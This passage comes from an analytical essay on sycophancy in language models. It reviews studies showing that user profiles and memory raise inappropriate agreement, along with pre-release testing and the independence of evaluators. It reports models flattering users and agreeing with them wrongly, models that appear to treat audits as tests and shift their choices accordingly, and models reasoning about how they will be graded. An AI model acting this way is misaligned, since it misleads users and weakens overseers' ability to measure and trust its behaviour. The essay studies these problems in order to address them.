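Adding the user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding a different person's profile had little effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. The people were invented and the messages were written to fit them, so the experiment shows how sensitive the models are to a profile but not how often real users get worse answers.

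*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students took their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini, asking an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories based on Reddit posts. The forum's readers had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

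| Model | Sycophantic answers without background | Change with conversation history, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles contained less information than the conversations they came from but had a much larger effect in three models. Jain and colleagues suggest this may be because each profile came with a prompt telling the models to personalise their answers. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 15 points, although the researchers had to exclude many of the long conversations because it responded to them with gibberish.

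GPT 5.1's result and the tiny effect on Claude 4.6 Opus suggest that a model can receive a profile without becoming much more agreeable. Developers may therefore be able to keep the profile and solve part of the problem through training or better instructions.

### What a model loses without the profile

A user's profile sometimes contains a reason to disagree with the user. When a man with kidney disease asks for help with a high-protein diet, a model can warn him if his profile mentions the disease. Without that information, it may just write the meal plan.

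Kelley and Riedl (2026) found some evidence of this benefit in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models 250 requests for personal advice, with and without an invented profile of the user, and had another model compare the two answers. The answer written with the profile accepted the user's view of the problem more readily in only 27 per cent of pairs, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Models given a profile were thus more likely to question the user's view, and they were also more comforting and less direct.

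When the models judged Reddit quarrels, the profile did not consistently change whom they blamed. This seems to conflict with the large increases that Jain and colleagues found using stories from the same forum. The difference may arise because Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models to use the profile, which would fit the suspicion that such an instruction causes much of the harm.

Profiles had the opposite effect in debates. After a user agreed or disagreed with a model's argument, the answer written with a profile was more open to the user's position in 70 per cent of pairs. In ten-round debates with one model, a profile alone did not significantly increase how often the model abandoned its position. The model gave way more often when the opponent, played by another AI, also argued from made-up personal experience. Hiding the profile in every conversation would therefore protect the model's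 independence in arguments but remove a useful check on some advice.

Developers could instead let the model see only the details relevant to the question. Zewe's MIT News article about the study of 38 students, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, reports that the researchers also recommend flagging excessive agreement and letting users limit personalisation during long conversations. They did not test these ideas. A control that users have to operate may do little for people who enjoy being agreed with, since they have the least reason to use it.

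A model can work out what developers have withheld, just as an arbitrator can guess which side appointed him. Jain and colleagues asked two models to infer students' political views from their conversations. The students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's descriptions as at least somewhat accurate in 71 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45 per cent. A model's explanations of political topics moved towards a student's views only when it had inferred those views correctly.

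A user's message often contains the opinion that the model should ignore. Developers could have one model restate the question neutrally and another answer it, much as the intermediary in a blind appointment hides which party chose the arbitrator. But the first model would have to remove the user's opinion without removing facts, which is difficult when the user is the only source of those facts. Cheng and colleagues' third-person rewrites, which resemble this method, changed GPT-4o's verdicts only a little.

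### Tests before release

After its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI concluded that problems with a model's personality and behaviour should block a launch, according to a blog post by Willison (2025). But the company still decides which risks to test for. Nine days before the update began, it removed mass manipulation from the risks its safety framework required it to assess before release, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

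By September 2026, OpenAI required its most capable models to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use them widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on its new model, describes tests of whether the model respects security rules and stays within its authority. OpenAI also checks for what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. This is close to what Cotra feared, a model that knowingly seeks approval. However, OpenAI can count only the cases in which the model writes such reasoning down.

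Anthropic measures sycophancy directly, and in its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 it describes sycophancy as markedly improved compared with Sonnet 4.6. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online review of company announcements, reports that the earlier models Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70 to 85 per cent lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. These percentages are hard to interpret without the original rate, because falls from 50 sycophantic answers in 100 to 10 and from 5 to 1 are both reductions of 80 per cent.

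Scores from different companies or different years are even harder to compare. OpenAI warns in its GPT-6 Astra report that its test questions, policies and graders change over time, so readers generally should not compare new results with those in older reports. Even if a company honestly reports an improvement with every release, nobody may be able to tell how much its models have improved overall.

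A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company had audited Mythos 5.2 in simulated conversations while examining its internal activity. In 43 per cent of them, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

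These audits covered much more than sycophancy, but the same problem affects sycophancy tests. A user who states an obvious falsehood and asks if it is right sounds like an examiner. If a model corrects examiners more readily than customers, its score will make it look more honest than it is.

### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Outside evaluators can check a company's claims, but they may have a reappointment incentive of their own. METR, an independent organisation, has evaluated models from several developers before release, when only the developer can grant access. An evaluator that charges no fee still needs this access and may fear losing it after a harsh report. None of this shows that METR has softened its findings, but its position resembles that of Gujarat's auditors before the reform, when factories chose who audited them.

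A regulator could apply the Gujarat rules to AI by assigning evaluators to developers at random, paying the evaluators from a common fund and having someone else repeat part of their work. Repeating the work is much easier for AI models than for treaty disputes, because anyone can put the same questions to a released model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who did their research at Meta, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI without depending on those companies for reappointment. They found almost no inappropriate agreement in some Claude models, a result that is more credible because researchers at a rival company have an interest in finding faults.

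However, repeat tests can't replace access before release. Outsiders usually work through the programming interface, and Klem and Peters found that some models behave quite differently there than in the consumer app. Because they worked through the interface, Jain and colleagues could not test the companies' own memory features and had to build a simple version. An evaluator's independence therefore matters most for the products and early versions that outsiders can inspect only if the developer lets them.

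### When the user is right

A model can also become too reluctant to agree. Anthropic reports good news about Sonnet 5's sycophancy but has a reservation about "wet blanket" (discouraging) responses. Tests that count only how often a model wrongly agrees can't detect this reluctance, and a developer that relies on them may reward it.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Users object to all 20 wrong answers and supply the correct ones, but they also object to 20 of the right answers. A model that always gives way corrects 20 mistakes and makes 20 new ones, so it ends with 80 right answers, the same as a model that never gives way. Yet the first model would fail the usual sycophancy test and the second would get a perfect score. SycEval, one of the tests Yang and colleagues used, can record both kinds of change, but they focused on cases in which the model abandoned a correct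 answer.

The agreement penalty carries a similar risk. It should apply only when the user is wrong, but a detector will sometimes mistake a valid claim for a false one. If the starting model accepts a valid claim 90 per cent of the time, agreement scores 1, disagreement scores 0.5 and β is 2, normal training would raise acceptance to 96 per cent. If developers mistakenly applied the penalty of 1.36 from the earlier example, acceptance would fall to 62 per cent, and the model would dispute a correct user more than a third of the time.

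Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader counts unwarranted challenges separately from unwarranted agreement, and developers could report both rates for every release. That would make it easy to spot a model that lowered one rate only by raising the other.

### Counterparts that are missing

The table matches the rules for human decision-makers with their nearest counterparts for AI models.

| Rule for people | Nearest counterpart for AI models | Evidence |
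|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the auditor | Raters who did not write the question | Proposed, with indirect evidence only |
| Pay for accuracy | Rewards for checkable answers | Tested in two open models, with no clear reduction |
| Duty of impartiality | Instructions to put accuracy first | Tested; models keep more correct answers, but users like them less |
| Blind appointment | Withholding profiles and memory | Tested; most models agree less, but some advice suffers |
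| Repeat inspections | Sycophancy tests before and after release | In use; effect on released models not isolated |
| Disclosure | Warnings to users | Tested; trust falls, but influence hardly changes |
| Single, non-renewable term | None | |
| Limits on repeat appointments | None | |
| An opponent who can object | None in an ordinary chat | |

The agreement penalty and data reweighting, both still largely proposals, are missing from the first column because nobody can adjust the rewards or experiences that shaped an arbitrator's mind.

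Limiting judges to a single term worked at the European Court of Human Rights because sitting judges could change their behaviour once reappointment was no longer possible. A finished model has no future reward to lose, so setting a retirement date would not change its behaviour. A company could promise not to train its next model on users' reactions, which would remove one way that approval affects later behaviour, but the company would still want those users to renew their subscriptions.

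Limits on repeat appointments would fail for a similar reason. A user who had to change assistants every month would keep getting models that other companies had trained in much the same way.

The absence of an opposing party is harder to make up for. A developer can instruct a model to consider the other person's side, but the model still won't have that person's account, and someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel usually hasn't told the other person they're asking.
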